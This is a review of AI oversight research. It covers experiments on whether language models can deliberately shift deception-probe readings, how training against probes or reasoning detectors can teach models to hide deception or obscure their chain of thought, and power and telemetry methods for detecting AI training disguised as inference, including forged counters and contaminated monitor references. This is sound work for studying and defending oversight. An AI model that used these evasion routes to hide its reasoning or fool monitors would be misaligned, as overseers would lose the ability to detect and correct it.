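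*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) removed the clues from the text. Models had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and maximise a score without being told what it measured. In some sessions the score rewarded activations that a probe read as positive, moral or true, and in others it rewarded the opposite. Half of the 120 comparisons between these sessions used the probe's output, and half used the models' own judgements of the sentence. Of the 120, 45 showed a significant difference in the expected direction, but only 8 of the 40 comparisons involving true or false statements did.

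All the effects were small, with a standardised difference (the gap between the averages divided by the standard deviation) below 0.5. If the scores are normally distributed, a difference of 0.5 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.64. Aoki and colleagues point out that failure on their task doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability.

Baldelli and colleagues then tested ten open models. When the models could write their own sentences, Gemma-4-31B moved its score by 24 points on a scale where 98% of ordinary readings fall within a 100-point range. But other models also wrote sentences for Gemma and saw the same scores. They did about as well as their general skill at the task predicted, so Gemma gained no detectable advantage from access to its own activations.

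With the sentence fixed, three of the ten models still showed some control. After 30 turns, the gap between sessions where the goal was a higher score and those where it was a lower one was 1.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B, 1.1 for Qwen3.6-27B and only 0.4 for Gemma-4-31B. These figures are net of the changes in matching sessions with random scores.

Baldelli and colleagues also tested eight of the models against monitors for deception and five other properties. On average across the monitors, no model lowered its score as instructed, and one raised it by about a point. Letting the models reason in writing before each sentence gave them no lasting control, and telling them what the monitor measured made them do worse.

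The monitors' scores nevertheless drifted by tens of points during a session, whether the feedback was real or random. For these models, then, ordinary changes in a conversation threaten the reliability of a fixed threshold much more than deliberate control does.

A finding by Kowalski and colleagues, summarised by Baldelli and colleagues, may explain why raising a score is easier than lowering it. Models told not to think about a concept reduced its representation only to the level it would have had if nobody had mentioned it. This doesn't show what happens when a model needs the concept for its task, as a deceptive model would need some representation of the truth or of its audience.

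The neurofeedback experiments gave the models unusually good conditions for altering their readings, because each model received a score after every turn. A model with no information about a reading has no score to learn from and no instruction to change it. These results therefore suggest that such a reading would be hard for today's open models to alter deliberately within a conversation. But an alarm that visibly blocks an agent's action gives the agent information about the monitor, so an operator should keep alarms out of the model's context where possible. Most of the models in the fixed-sentence tests had between 8 and 32 billion parameters and the largest had 70 billion, so frontier models may have more control.

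### Readings used in training

Training can change a model's internal readings even if the model has no information about them. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever a deception probe gives a high score. Training then adjusts the weights in whatever way reduces the penalty. The model might become more honest, or it might represent its deception in a form that the probe doesn't detect. Both changes lower the score equally, so the penalty does not favour honesty.

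Simple selection has the same problem. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate behaviours are deceptive and a probe catches 90 of them. If the developer removes every behaviour the probe flags, 10 deceptive ones remain. The model is much safer, but it now gets a perfect score because the probe misses all 10. A second probe not used in the selection could catch most of those 10 if its errors were independent of the first probe's. Real training could leave more than 10, because it can also create new deceptive behaviours that the first probe misses.

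The same thing happens with written reasoning. Ji-An and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI's reasoning models obscured their chain of thought after being trained to satisfy a detector. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts in an issue brief that developers may sometimes want to train on the written reasoning anyway. Process supervision, which rewards a model for its reasoning steps as well as its answer, might improve safety enough to justify making the model harder to monitor.

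*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, gives a more optimistic view of activations. It argues that text-only monitors may become unreliable under optimisation pressure, and reports promising early results from methods that read a model's internals. Even so, a developer would need a separate reading to check whether the first was still reliable.

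Holding a probe out of training preserves more of its value, but not necessarily all of it. Training against one probe may change the representation that the held-out probe reads. Repeated use can also make a held-out probe less useful, though more slowly. If the developer discards each model that fails the held-out test and trains another until one passes, it is selecting for models that the probe can't catch.

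### What AISI expects to erode

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, AISI, May 2026) recommends that developers keep their most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training. It adds that a held-out source should be unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the sources developers train against. The report draws on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, non-profits and universities. It identifies more than twenty ways oversight could degrade, and concludes that much of today's oversight depends on properties that are likely to erode unless someone intervenes.

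Those properties include text-based reasoning, a limited ability to game evaluations and, most relevant to probes, internal representations that humans can interpret. According to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, current systems have these properties but future systems may not. The experts disagreed about how far models will develop concepts that humans don't share, and about whether architectures that reason entirely in internal states will replace those that reason in writing. If they do, auditors would depend more on activations, which might also be getting harder to interpret.

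Future systems might also store memories as vectors instead of text or keep updating their weights between sessions. If the weights kept changing, an auditor using a probe could no longer assume that the model in use has the same representations as the one on which the probe was fitted. Taylor and colleagues regard methods that read a model's internals as a promising backstop, but not yet mature enough to compensate for losses elsewhere. Simple probes are entering production, while more advanced methods remain experimental.

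In personal comments on the report, Taylor describes present oversight as fairly decent. Auditors can usually find a hidden goal that researchers have built into a model if the model is aware of having it. They find it much harder to detect problems the model isn't introspectively aware of, such as an isolated backdoor, a behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. This complicates the worry about introspection, because a model that represents its own goals more clearly might be better at hiding them, but there would also be more for a probe to detect.

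Taylor suggests measuring representational drift, the change in a model's concepts during reinforcement learning, and checking whether it makes probes harder to train afterwards. A developer could start by running an old probe and a newly fitted one on the same labelled examples after each stage of training. If only the old probe gets worse, the representation has probably moved. If both get worse, the model may no longer represent the property in a form a linear probe can read. AISI warns that developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on, so some of the loss could go unnoticed.

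## How computation shows up in power, timing and counters

A model's representations may not stay readable, but whatever form they take, a chip has to draw power to compute them. Most large models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many thousands of multiplications at once. That work affects the GPU's power draw, timing and hardware counters.

### Why the numbers affect the power

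A chip draws some power whenever it is on, and more when its transistors switch. The switching power is roughly

P ≈ α · C · V² · f

where C is the capacitance of the circuit (how much charge it stores per volt), V is the supply voltage, f is the clock frequency in cycles per second, and α is the activity, the share of the circuit that switches in an average cycle. The activity depends on the data. A wire that goes from 0 to 1 between cycles has to charge, while a wire that keeps its value uses almost no switching energy.

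In four-bit binary, 6 is 0110, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000. If a multiplier's input goes from 7 to 8, all four bits change, but if it goes from 7 to 6, only one does. Both steps change the number by 1, so the multiplier's power use depends on the bit patterns and their order, and only indirectly on what the numbers represent.

In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) multiplied pairs of 16,384 × 16,384 matrices on an NVIDIA A100 data-centre GPU. The GPU drew about 239 W on average when every element of a matrix had the same value. With random elements it drew about 398 W, or 67% more, for the same number of multiplications. Dividing the extra 159 W by 19.4 trillion operations per second gives about 8 picojoules per operation. This is an upper limit on the energy of the arithmetic, because it includes moving the numbers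 around the chip. Power also depended on how the values were arranged. When a matrix was half zeros and half random numbers, finely interleaved, the GPU drew as much power as it did for a fully random one.

In *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, Gregersen, Patel and Choukse (2024) tried more patterns and number formats with smaller matrices, and found that power changed by up to 38%. Sorting the values lowered power, while changing the spread of a random distribution made no significant difference. The main trends held on two other data-centre GPUs. Gregersen and colleagues suspect that bit flips are the cause but didn't isolate their effect, and similar bits didn't always lower power.

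These experiments compare artificial extremes. In a working model, the weights are the same for every answer and only the activations change. The activations probably have a similar spread and mix of bits whether the model is producing a true sentence or a false one, so the difference in power between two answers should be far smaller than 67% or 38%.

The values being multiplied can affect timing too. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, timed matrix products on NVIDIA's newer B300. Setting all the weights to zero cut the time by 21% for an ordinary product and by 39% for the grouped product used in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. Switching from normally to uniformly distributed random weights changed the times by less than 5%, but weights with random signs and a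 fixed magnitude cut the grouped product's time by 16%. This was a single run with no record of power or clock speed, so it doesn't establish the cause.

Run times may differ because a GPU lowers its clock when it reaches its power limit, so inputs that need more power take longer to process. In a separate test of very large matrix products, Tao and colleagues saw B300s at their limit slow from 1,174 to 960 MHz. This explanation would also fit the earlier results. In Bhalachandra and colleagues' test, multiplying random matrices brought the A100 almost to its 400 W rating and ran 4% slower than multiplying fixed ones. Gregersen and colleagues chose a matrix size that didn't consistently push the GPU to its limit, and their run times stayed the same to within microseconds.

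### From one token to the supply cable

Suppose a model is about to complete "The capital of Australia is". At each layer, the GPU multiplies the current token's activation vector by matrices of weights. It fetches each weight from memory, uses it for one multiplication and one addition, and doesn't need it again until the next token.

Generating one token with a model of 4 billion two-byte weights requires reading 8 GB from memory and performing 8 billion operations. Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, ran models of this size on an NVIDIA H200, whose memory supplies 4.8 TB per second and whose arithmetic units peak at 989 trillion operations per second. At those rates, reading the weights takes at least 1.67 milliseconds and the arithmetic only 0.008 milliseconds. Generation is therefore memory-bound, meaning the arithmetic units spend most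 of their time waiting for weights.

Each weight that arrives changes the bits on wires, in registers and in multipliers. The transistors that switch draw charge from the chip's supply. Voltage regulators on the circuit board replace this charge with current from the power cable, smoothing out the fastest changes. A sensor on the cable measures the whole board's draw, including the memory and the regulators' losses.

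The GPU fetches the same weights in the same order whether the model outputs "Sydney" or "Canberra". The activations, which do differ, are far fewer than the weights, so the GPU draws most of its current for work that is identical for both answers.

Ma and colleagues measured 147 to 292 W during memory-bound generation on a GPU rated at 700 W. Power was low partly because, in their set-up, the GPU also stood idle between operations while the host computer prepared the next one. When the GPU reads a prompt, by contrast, it processes all the tokens at once and uses each weight many times, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. Such differences are more useful for telling one kind of job from another, such as training from inference, than for judging an answer.

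### Sensors on the board

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have a power sensor on the circuit board. The supply current passes through a small resistor, and the voltage across it indicates the current. Software reads the result through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML) or nvidia-smi, a command-line tool built on it.

*Part-Time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) tested nvidia-smi's power readings on more than 70 GPUs. When the same program ran four times in a row on an A100, the readings ranged from 80 to 200 W. The A100 reports a new value about every 100 milliseconds, but each value averages only 25 milliseconds of activity, so three quarters of the running time goes unmeasured. The H100's "instant" reading has the same gap, while its default reading averages over a full second.

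Suppose a GPU alternates between drawing 200 W and 80 W every 50 milliseconds, for an average of 140 W. The sensor reports 200 W if its 25-millisecond window falls within the busy half of the cycle, and 80 W if it falls within the quiet half. When the GPU's cycle is slightly longer or shorter than the sensor's, the window drifts from one half to the other, and the readings show a slow swing in power that isn't real, an error called aliasing. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) describes the same problem for AMD's GPUs, along with delays and filtering that can hide short spikes.

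Even a steady power reading can be wrong. NVIDIA documented an accuracy within 5 W, but Yang and colleagues found errors of roughly 5%, which is 35 W on a 700 W GPU. Each GPU's error is almost proportional to its true power, so comparing two jobs on the same GPU is much more reliable than comparing two GPUs.

NVML also provides a running total of energy. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) prefers differences in this total to power readings, because a one-second average misses short bursts of generation. Ma and colleagues found that the energy counter updates only about ten times a second, so they made every run last at least two seconds. In their generation runs, the counter and the summed power readings agreed to within 2%. MUC.DAI (2026), an institute at Munich's university of applied sciences, reports that the counter often returns stale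 values for intervals below 100 milliseconds. It recommends adding up power readings instead, unless someone has validated the counter.

Power readings can have large errors even when they are averaged over a short window. *FinGraV* (2024) used readings averaged over one millisecond, and the error was about 20% for a matrix product that ran longer than that window and 80% for one that ran much shorter.

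### Sensors on the cable

A current sensor on the supply cable can take readings much faster, and its readings don't pass through the GPU's own software. *PowerSensor3* (van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues, 2025) describes an open design that takes 20,000 readings per second and costs less than €100 in parts. It senses the current through its magnetic field and measures the voltage separately, because the voltage can change under load. A GPU card can also draw up to 75 W through its slot, so a complete measurement also needs an adapter between the slot and the card.

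Power is voltage U times current I. If the two readings have errors E_u and E_i, the error in the power is

E_p = √( (U·E_i)² + (I·E_u)² + (E_i·E_u)² )

For the module that fits a GPU's power connector, U is 12 V, I is up to 20 A, and the worst-case errors are 0.0286 V and 0.41 A. The formula gives a power error of about 5 W, nearly all of it from the current reading. Clamping a sensor around the cable is less invasive, but Yang and colleagues note that clamp meters are generally less accurate.

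The sampling rate determines whether a sensor can separate one token from the next. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, ran a 27-billion-parameter model on two GPUs and got about 48 tokens per second when it answered one request at a time. At that speed, the instruments compare as follows:

| Instrument | What it measures | New readings per second | Readings per token |
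|---|---|---|---|
| Server management sensors | The whole server | 1 | 0.02 |
| NVML | One GPU board | About 10 | 0.2 |
| Intel's energy counters | Processor and main memory | 1,000 | 21 |
| PowerSensor3 | Supply cable and slot | 20,000 | 417 |

PowerSensor3 is fast enough to follow individual tokens in this case, but not necessarily individual operations. If a 4-billion-parameter model with 32 layers ran at the H200's full memory speed, each layer would take about 52 microseconds, long enough for only one reading.

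A sensor placed further from the chip is easier to install but also measures the power drawn by other equipment. In Luo and colleagues' server, the GPUs accounted for only 55 to 59% of the energy. The rest went to the processors, cooling fans, power conversion and other parts, some of which keep running while the GPUs are idle.

### Hardware counters

GPUs also contain circuits that count events, such as instructions executed or cycles in which the matrix units are active. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, a study from NVIDIA, combine the share of active cycles with the clock speed:

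utilisation = (active cycles / total cycles) × (current clock / maximum clock)

If the matrix units are active in 40% of cycles and the clock runs at three quarters of its maximum speed, the GPU is doing about 30% of the matrix arithmetic it could. The count of active cycles covers the whole measurement window, but the clock speed is read at a single instant, so one result can be well off and users need to average many.

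This measurement worked as an independent check on one training job that ran on 288 GPUs. The job's software reported a utilisation of 54.27%, one of the highest in the fleet, but the counters showed 25.58%. The software had used a formula that didn't suit the model's architecture, and this error didn't affect the counters. Across 608 training jobs, the counters' figures and the software's had a correlation of 0.78. However, the counters measure only the amount of arithmetic, which is about the same for true and false output.

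Counters can also show that a GPU has run something other than the intended program. In *ShadowScope*, Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues (2025) recorded counter readings during trusted runs and compared later runs with them. In controlled conditions, they detected up to 100% of attacks on GPU programs, with a false-positive rate as low as zero. They found that existing counters were slow to sample and added overhead. Many operators also disable software access to the counters because the readings can leak information about other users' work. The method also assumes that nobody can tamper with the counters, which may be reasonable if the threat is an outside attacker but is a much stronger assumption if the threat is the operator.

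### Other users and changing clocks

A commercial server usually processes many users' requests in a batch, so each weight it fetches is used for all of them. When Luo and colleagues raised the load from 1 to 16 requests per second, output rose from 401 to 1,494 tokens per second, but the two GPUs' power draw rose only from 662 to 802 W. At the higher loads, the GPUs processed up to about 20 requests at once.

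If 20 requests share 802 W equally, each uses about 40 W. Suppose, for illustration, that a false answer raised its own share by 1%, or 0.4 W. If the shares of the other 19 requests also vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.4 W, their total has a standard deviation of √19 × 0.4, or about 1.7 W. Assuming a normal distribution, even a perfect sensor would then have an AUROC of only 0.56 for that answer, because the interference comes from real differences in power. Nothing in these power studies suggests that falsehood has a consistent effect of any size.

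Power management adds further variation. According to Pedersen and colleagues, a GPU's clock can change by hundreds of megahertz several times a second, even during one sustained operation. Lowering the clock also lowers the voltage, so switching power falls by a larger percentage than frequency does. If frequency and voltage both fall by 10%, switching power falls by about 27% (1 − 0.9³). Total power falls less, because much of it doesn't depend on clock speed. Ma and colleagues had to cut the clock by 80% to reduce total power by about a third.

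Some of these changes have nothing to do with the job. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the firmware sometimes ran the same kind of job at 1,590 MHz instead of 1,830 MHz. For one model, this lowered the power from a little over 200 W to 192 W. Gregersen and colleagues saw readings shift by up to 10 W when their cloud provider moved them to another virtual machine. They attribute this to manufacturing differences between GPUs. A verifier could correct for some of this variation by recording the clock speed and calibrating each GPU, but would then depend on more readings from the operator's hardware.

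### The data-processing inequality

A theorem of information theory limits what any of these instruments could reveal, however good they become. Let T be whether an answer is true, R a complete record of the computation that produced it, and S a physical signal such as the current. The mutual information I(T; S) is the average amount, in bits, by which knowing S reduces uncertainty about T. The data-processing inequality states that if S depends on T only through R, then

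I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R)

The proof takes one step. The information that R and S together carry about T can be split up in two ways:

I(T; R) + I(T; S | R) = I(T; S) + I(T; R | S)

The second term on the left is what S adds for someone who already has R, which is zero by assumption. The last term on the right can't be negative, so I(T; S) can't exceed I(T; R).

Suppose half of all answers are false, and the best possible reading of the record gives the right verdict 90% of the time, whether the answer is true or false. This verdict carries 0.53 bits of information about the truth. If the current reveals only that verdict, and the verdict inferred from the current differs from it 30% of the time, the inferred verdict matches the truth in 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 66%, of cases. The inferred verdict carries 0.08 bits, and no analysis of the current alone can recover the rest.

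The theorem doesn't rank real detectors, because a probe reads only a small part of the record, often one direction at one layer. A current sensor could in principle outperform a bad probe. The theorem's assumption can also fail. If an operator sent the hardest questions to the hottest servers, temperature would affect the current, and the current would partly predict errors for reasons outside the computation. That link would disappear as soon as the operator changed the routing.

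A physical signal can therefore improve on a complete set of activations only in integrity, access or cost. The theorem applies only if the record is genuine. If an operator can edit or withhold the activations, a verifier may learn more from a current reading that the operator can't alter than from the record the operator supplies. Access could matter even when the operator is honest, because a company that won't share its weights or its users' text might accept a sensor on a cable. Cost is a weaker argument. PowerSensor3 is cheap and requires no change to the model's software, but a probe adds very little computation for an operator who is already running the model, so the saving matters mostly to an outsider.

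## Identifying a workload from physical signals

Physical signals can establish what kind of job a chip is running, which some proposals for governing AI depend on knowing. A draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would restrict large training runs but allow inference, the use of a finished model. A verifier would have to tell the two apart on hardware that someone else runs. The treaty's checks include outside measurements of power, heat and network traffic, but according to the treaty these would give only "some clues about operations". It also provides for inspectors and for mechanisms built into the chips.

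### The signature of a training step

A training step starts with a forward pass, in which the model processes a batch of text and predicts each next token. The backward pass then calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Finally, the optimiser updates the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass.

The optimiser update stands out because it moves a lot of data but does very little arithmetic. For a model with 4 billion weights and a step of 4,096 tokens, the forward and backward passes together need about 6 operations per weight per token, or 98 trillion in total. An H200 running at its peak rate takes about 0.1 seconds to do them.

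Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages for each weight. It reads the weight, both averages and the result of the backward pass, then writes back the weight and the averages. At two bytes per number, that is 14 bytes per weight or 56 GB in total, which the H200's memory takes about 12 milliseconds to move. The update lasts more than a tenth as long as the two passes but does about a two-thousandth of their arithmetic. Like text generation, the update is memory-bound, so the current drops.

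Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, observed this dip in the supply current of an H200. The update was quieter than the phases around it, and more of its signal was at lower frequencies. The phases differed most clearly below 200 Hz.

Training on many GPUs adds a slower cycle to the power draw, because the GPUs compute together and then pause to exchange their results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites published measurements in which this cycle repeats about once per second and power falls by roughly 30% during the exchange.

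Total energy is less distinctive. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, point out that training on a token takes about three times as much computation as inference on it. But power measurements alone don't show how many tokens the chip has processed, and a busy inference server may use as much energy as a training job. The ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic is also ambiguous. It fell within the range for training in 101 of 286 non-training configurations that Rahman and Tajdari ran on an H100. Detectors therefore rely mainly on how the signal changes over time.

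### Telling training from inference

Rahman and Tajdari built their detector on telemetry, the readings that a chip or its software reports about itself. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current sensor around the GPU's power cable. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of sensor but gave the detector no examples of training.

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
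|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Nine on-chip readings, including power, temperature and memory use | Supply current | Supply current |
| Readings per second | 1 | About 10 million | About 200,000 |
| Hardware | Nine NVIDIA GPU types, up to 8 GPUs at a time | One H200 | One H200 |
| Data | 1,404 runs, about 117 GPU-hours | 930 genuine traces and 680 of training disguised as inference, 5 seconds each | 62 runs, 23.4 hours |
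| Fitted to | Labelled training, inference and other work | Labelled training, inference and other work | Declared work only |

Both detectors that learn from labelled examples are random forests, which are collections of decision trees that vote on the answer. They determine whether a job is AI work and, if so, whether it is training.

Rahman and Tajdari's detector classified 98.2% of 30-second windows correctly, with a false-positive rate of 3.06%. A GPU that ran only inference all day would produce 2,880 such windows and, at that rate, about 88 false alarms. The test held out whole runs, but the detector had usually trained on other runs of the same workload, including disguised ones.

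The detector transferred well to new hardware when its training data were varied. Rahman and Tajdari tested it on each of nine GPU types in turn, after training it on the other eight. Accuracy was 100% for eight of the types and over 99% for the other. Detectors trained on a single consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre GPUs.

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. They ran each model ten times in inference and ten times in each of three kinds of training, then added 250 traces of non-AI work. Their detector was 97% accurate on models left out of the fitting. A detector that always answered "training" would have been right for 55% of all the traces.

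The macro-F1 score corrects for this. The F1 score for each class is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of the detector's answers for that class that are right, and recall is the share of that class that the detector finds. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the three classes' F1 scores. A detector that always answered "training" would score 0.24, and Gargiulo and Kulp's detector scored 0.955.

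The detector didn't need such a fast sensor. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the sampling rate 256-fold, to about 38,000 readings per second, accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 94.6%. A more serious limitation is that the models in their inference traces processed prompts without generating text. Generation is usually memory-bound and loads the chip differently, so the 97% accuracy doesn't show how well the detector would do on an ordinary chat service. Every training trace also contained at least one complete optimiser update, but a five-second recording of a slower training job might not.

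### Training disguised as inference

An operator can try to hide a training run by making its signals look more like those of permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari tested a detector on 20 families of training disguised as inference or, in some cases, as other work. They trained the detector on 19 families at a time and tested it on the one left out.

The detector averaged 95.2% accuracy on disguises designed without inside knowledge of it, and 92.2% when the average included disguises designed with that knowledge. In the hardest case, it caught only 42.6% of disguised runs. Gargiulo and Kulp quote 98.2% as the average for unfamiliar disguises, but that is the figure for the whole collection. The detector's main weakness was unfamiliar disguises on a single GPU. It caught every case after training on examples of a disguise, and it caught at least 99.6% of disguised runs that used several GPUs,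 even when the disguise was unfamiliar.

Gargiulo and Kulp got similar results with the current sensor. They tested four disguises, again leaving one out of the training data each time. The detector caught at least 99% of cases for three of them and 48 to 88% (95% interval across models) for the fourth.

They improved the fourth result by looking directly for the optimiser update. Their extra rule measures the depth of the deepest dip in the current signal:

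depth = 1 − (lowest average over 20 milliseconds) / (median level)

If the signal's median level is 10 and its lowest 20-millisecond average is 3.2, the dip's depth is 1 − 3.2/10 = 0.68, which is typical of the disguised traces in the hardest case. Averaging over a long recording can hide changes in the detector's other measurements, but it can't hide this dip. The rule also checks the dip's frequencies, because the signal also drops when the chip is idle. The rule raised detection to at least 98%, but it caused a few more false alarms on recordings that hadn't been used to set it.

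The disguises reduced training throughput by 28.1 to 69.3% in the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the reduction. At those rates, a run that would normally take 30 days would take between 42 and 98. Some operators might accept that delay, and a disguise that slows training less may exist, since Gargiulo and Kulp tested only four disguises.

### Counters an operator can forge

All of Rahman and Tajdari's results assume that the telemetry is genuine. This assumption is plausible when a customer rents GPUs from a cloud provider, because the provider can usually read the counters without using the customer's software. But an operator who owns the hardware can report invented values or replay readings from a permitted job. A better classifier would not help, because the false readings could match permitted work exactly.

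Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, conclude that current commercial GPUs offer no trustworthy way to monitor their use. Anyone with enough privileges on the host can reset, forge or suppress the counters. Rahman and Tajdari would trust an operator's telemetry only with a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, a signed channel that detects replays, and attestation of the monitoring software. Attestation is a signed, hardware-rooted statement of which code and data a machine loaded.

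Monfared and colleagues propose giving the GPU problems to compute and timing its answers. If a problem that normally takes two seconds takes three, the GPU may be busy with something else. This method requires no trusted counters, but it shows how much of the chip is free, not what else the chip is doing. They describe the results as indicators of use, not proofs.

Readings from a current sensor owned by the verifier are more trustworthy because they never pass through the operator's software. To change them, the operator has to change what the chip does, which is why the disguises reduce throughput. But the verifier needs physical access to the hardware and, in Gargiulo and Kulp's view, probably a continuous presence on site. The verifier must also protect the sensor and know what equipment sits between the sensor and the chip.

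Power readings at the wall can complement the GPU's own counters because they include the rest of the computer, which those counters don't measure. Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's reported power with readings from a smart plug at the wall for 49 workloads on one desktop computer. The rest of the computer drew about 68 to 80 W in ordinary AI and scientific jobs, but 180 to 230 W in four of the disguise families, because the disguise made the main processor work hard.

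### Checking work against a declaration

A detector trained on examples of prohibited work may miss disguises its designers didn't anticipate. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes an alternative in which the operator declares what it will run, the verifier records the signals of that work, and anything sufficiently different raises an alarm. To hide prohibited work, the operator then has to make it look like specific declared jobs rather than just avoid looking like training.

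This calls for a one-class model, which learns what one kind of work looks like and measures how far new data depart from it. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a 2026 workshop paper, fitted such a model to power readings from Llama training runs. Qwen training runs were close to the Llama runs, while inference and the training of an image classifier were further away. BERT training fell near the boundary, so the power readings don't sharply separate language-model training from other work.

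Kimpson fitted an isolation forest, a one-class model, to three kinds of declared work: generating tokens, reading prompts and idling. The model makes random cuts through the data until each window of signal is separated from the rest. Unusual windows have fewer close neighbours, so they take fewer cuts to separate and get higher scores. Kimpson set the alarm threshold at the score that 95% of windows from separate recordings of declared work fell below.

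The model flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows of training disguised as inference. It also flagged 0.6% of token-generation windows and 0.1% of idle windows on the test day. To avoid reacting to single errors, the continuous monitor raised an alarm only if it flagged three of five consecutive windows.

On the test day, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training, lasting from 5.1 to 240 seconds, inside declared inference. The recordings cut four short, and the monitor detected the other 188, although 47 of those began while an alarm was already active. Kimpson counted the 47 as detected because the monitor rarely flagged the stretches between episodes, but excluded them from the median delay, which was 3.0 seconds.

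The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for nearly all of that time. It generated tokens for only 28 minutes, and the monitor raised no alarms in that period. With so little data, the true false-alarm rate during token generation could be as high as 6.3 an hour. The test day included no declared prompt reading.

A conventional classifier did nearly as well when Kimpson fitted it to labelled work from the same GPU. Two classifiers fitted to Gargiulo and Kulp's published traces were less reliable. One missed every window of the hidden run that most resembled declared work, while the other caught that run but classified all of the declared prompt reading as training. A verifier who had fitted a classifier to data from elsewhere could not have predicted which error it would make.

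An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means the chip did something undeclared, but not necessarily training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work. It also flagged every window of a run that computed weight updates but discarded them, so it trained no model. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which triggers an investigation but doesn't prove a violation.

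### Loud and silent failures

Kimpson's monitor relies on recordings of declared work as its reference. One part of the recordings is used to fit the model and the other to set the threshold. If the reference is wrong, the monitor can raise alarms on permitted work, or it can miss hidden training without raising any false alarms that would reveal the problem.

Suppose inspectors record token generation but forget to record the idle chip. When Kimpson tested this case, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip idled. Such a monitor is useless, but the verifier can see that something is wrong.

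The silent failure came from a smaller mistake. Kimpson fitted the model to token generation alone but included idle recordings when setting the threshold. The model had no examples of idling, so it gave those recordings high scores, which raised the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786. All the windows of disguised training that Kimpson tested scored between these two values, so the monitor flagged every one at the lower threshold and none at the higher one. With the higher threshold, it missed all 188 episodes but, like a working monitor, still raised no alarms on declared work.

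A dishonest operator could deliberately cause a silent failure if it managed to run training while the verifier was making the reference recordings. Either the threshold would rise or the model would learn to treat training as permitted, depending on which part of the reference the training contaminated.

The verifier can test the monitor by having the chip run training openly and checking for an alarm. Kimpson's working monitor flagged 100% of this known training, while the one made ineffective by idle recordings flagged 0.17%, so a single test would have exposed the failure.

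The same test can miss a smaller error in the threshold, because undisguised training is easier to detect than disguised training. Suppose declared work scores up to 0.60, disguised training scores 0.66 and undisguised training scores 0.70. A threshold of 0.62 catches both kinds of training. If contamination raises it to 0.68, the monitor still flags the known, undisguised training and passes the test, but misses the disguised training. In one such case, Kimpson found that the monitor flagged over 99% of known training and none of the hidden run closest to declared work.

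The type of training matters too. When Kimpson added some training to the data used to fit the model, the monitor stopped flagging one type of training but still flagged every window of another. A verifier who tested only the second type would have concluded that the monitor worked.

Known training is therefore a good test only if it resembles declared work as closely as the hidden training does, but the verifier can't be sure what the best disguise looks like. Preventing contamination is safer, and Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recordings under conditions that prevent the operator from training. Nuclear warhead inspectors have a similar problem when they compare each warhead with a template, because they first have to establish that the template is authentic.

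The reference should also cover several days. A short reference made from one run flagged 29% of token generation recorded on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of its own run.

### From one GPU to a data centre

The current-sensor studies each used a single H200, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters. Kimpson also didn't test an operator who adjusts the disguise in response to the detector, or the type of disguise that had worked best in the earlier studies. Leaving out that type is a large omission because the hidden run closest to declared work cleared the threshold by only a small margin. Rahman and Tajdari let disguises and detector adapt to each other over five rounds, and they trained models of up to 70 billion parameters. However, they never used more than eight GPUs in one machine, while the largest training runs use many thousands.

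A verifier could place one power meter at the entrance to a data centre instead of a sensor on every GPU. Kimpson and colleagues simulated this arrangement with a detector that follows the roughly once-a-second rhythm of training even when its frequency drifts. The meter needs to take only two readings per second. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute windows.

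A day has 288 such windows, so a 1% false-alarm rate would give about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine evidence from successive windows. For each window they calculate p, approximately the share of windows without training that score at least as high, and convert it to e = 1/(2√p). They multiply the e values and raise an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. A window with p = 0.25 leaves the product unchanged. The smallest possible p in their test is 1/5,001, which gives an e of about 35, so two such windows in a row are enough to raise an alarm.

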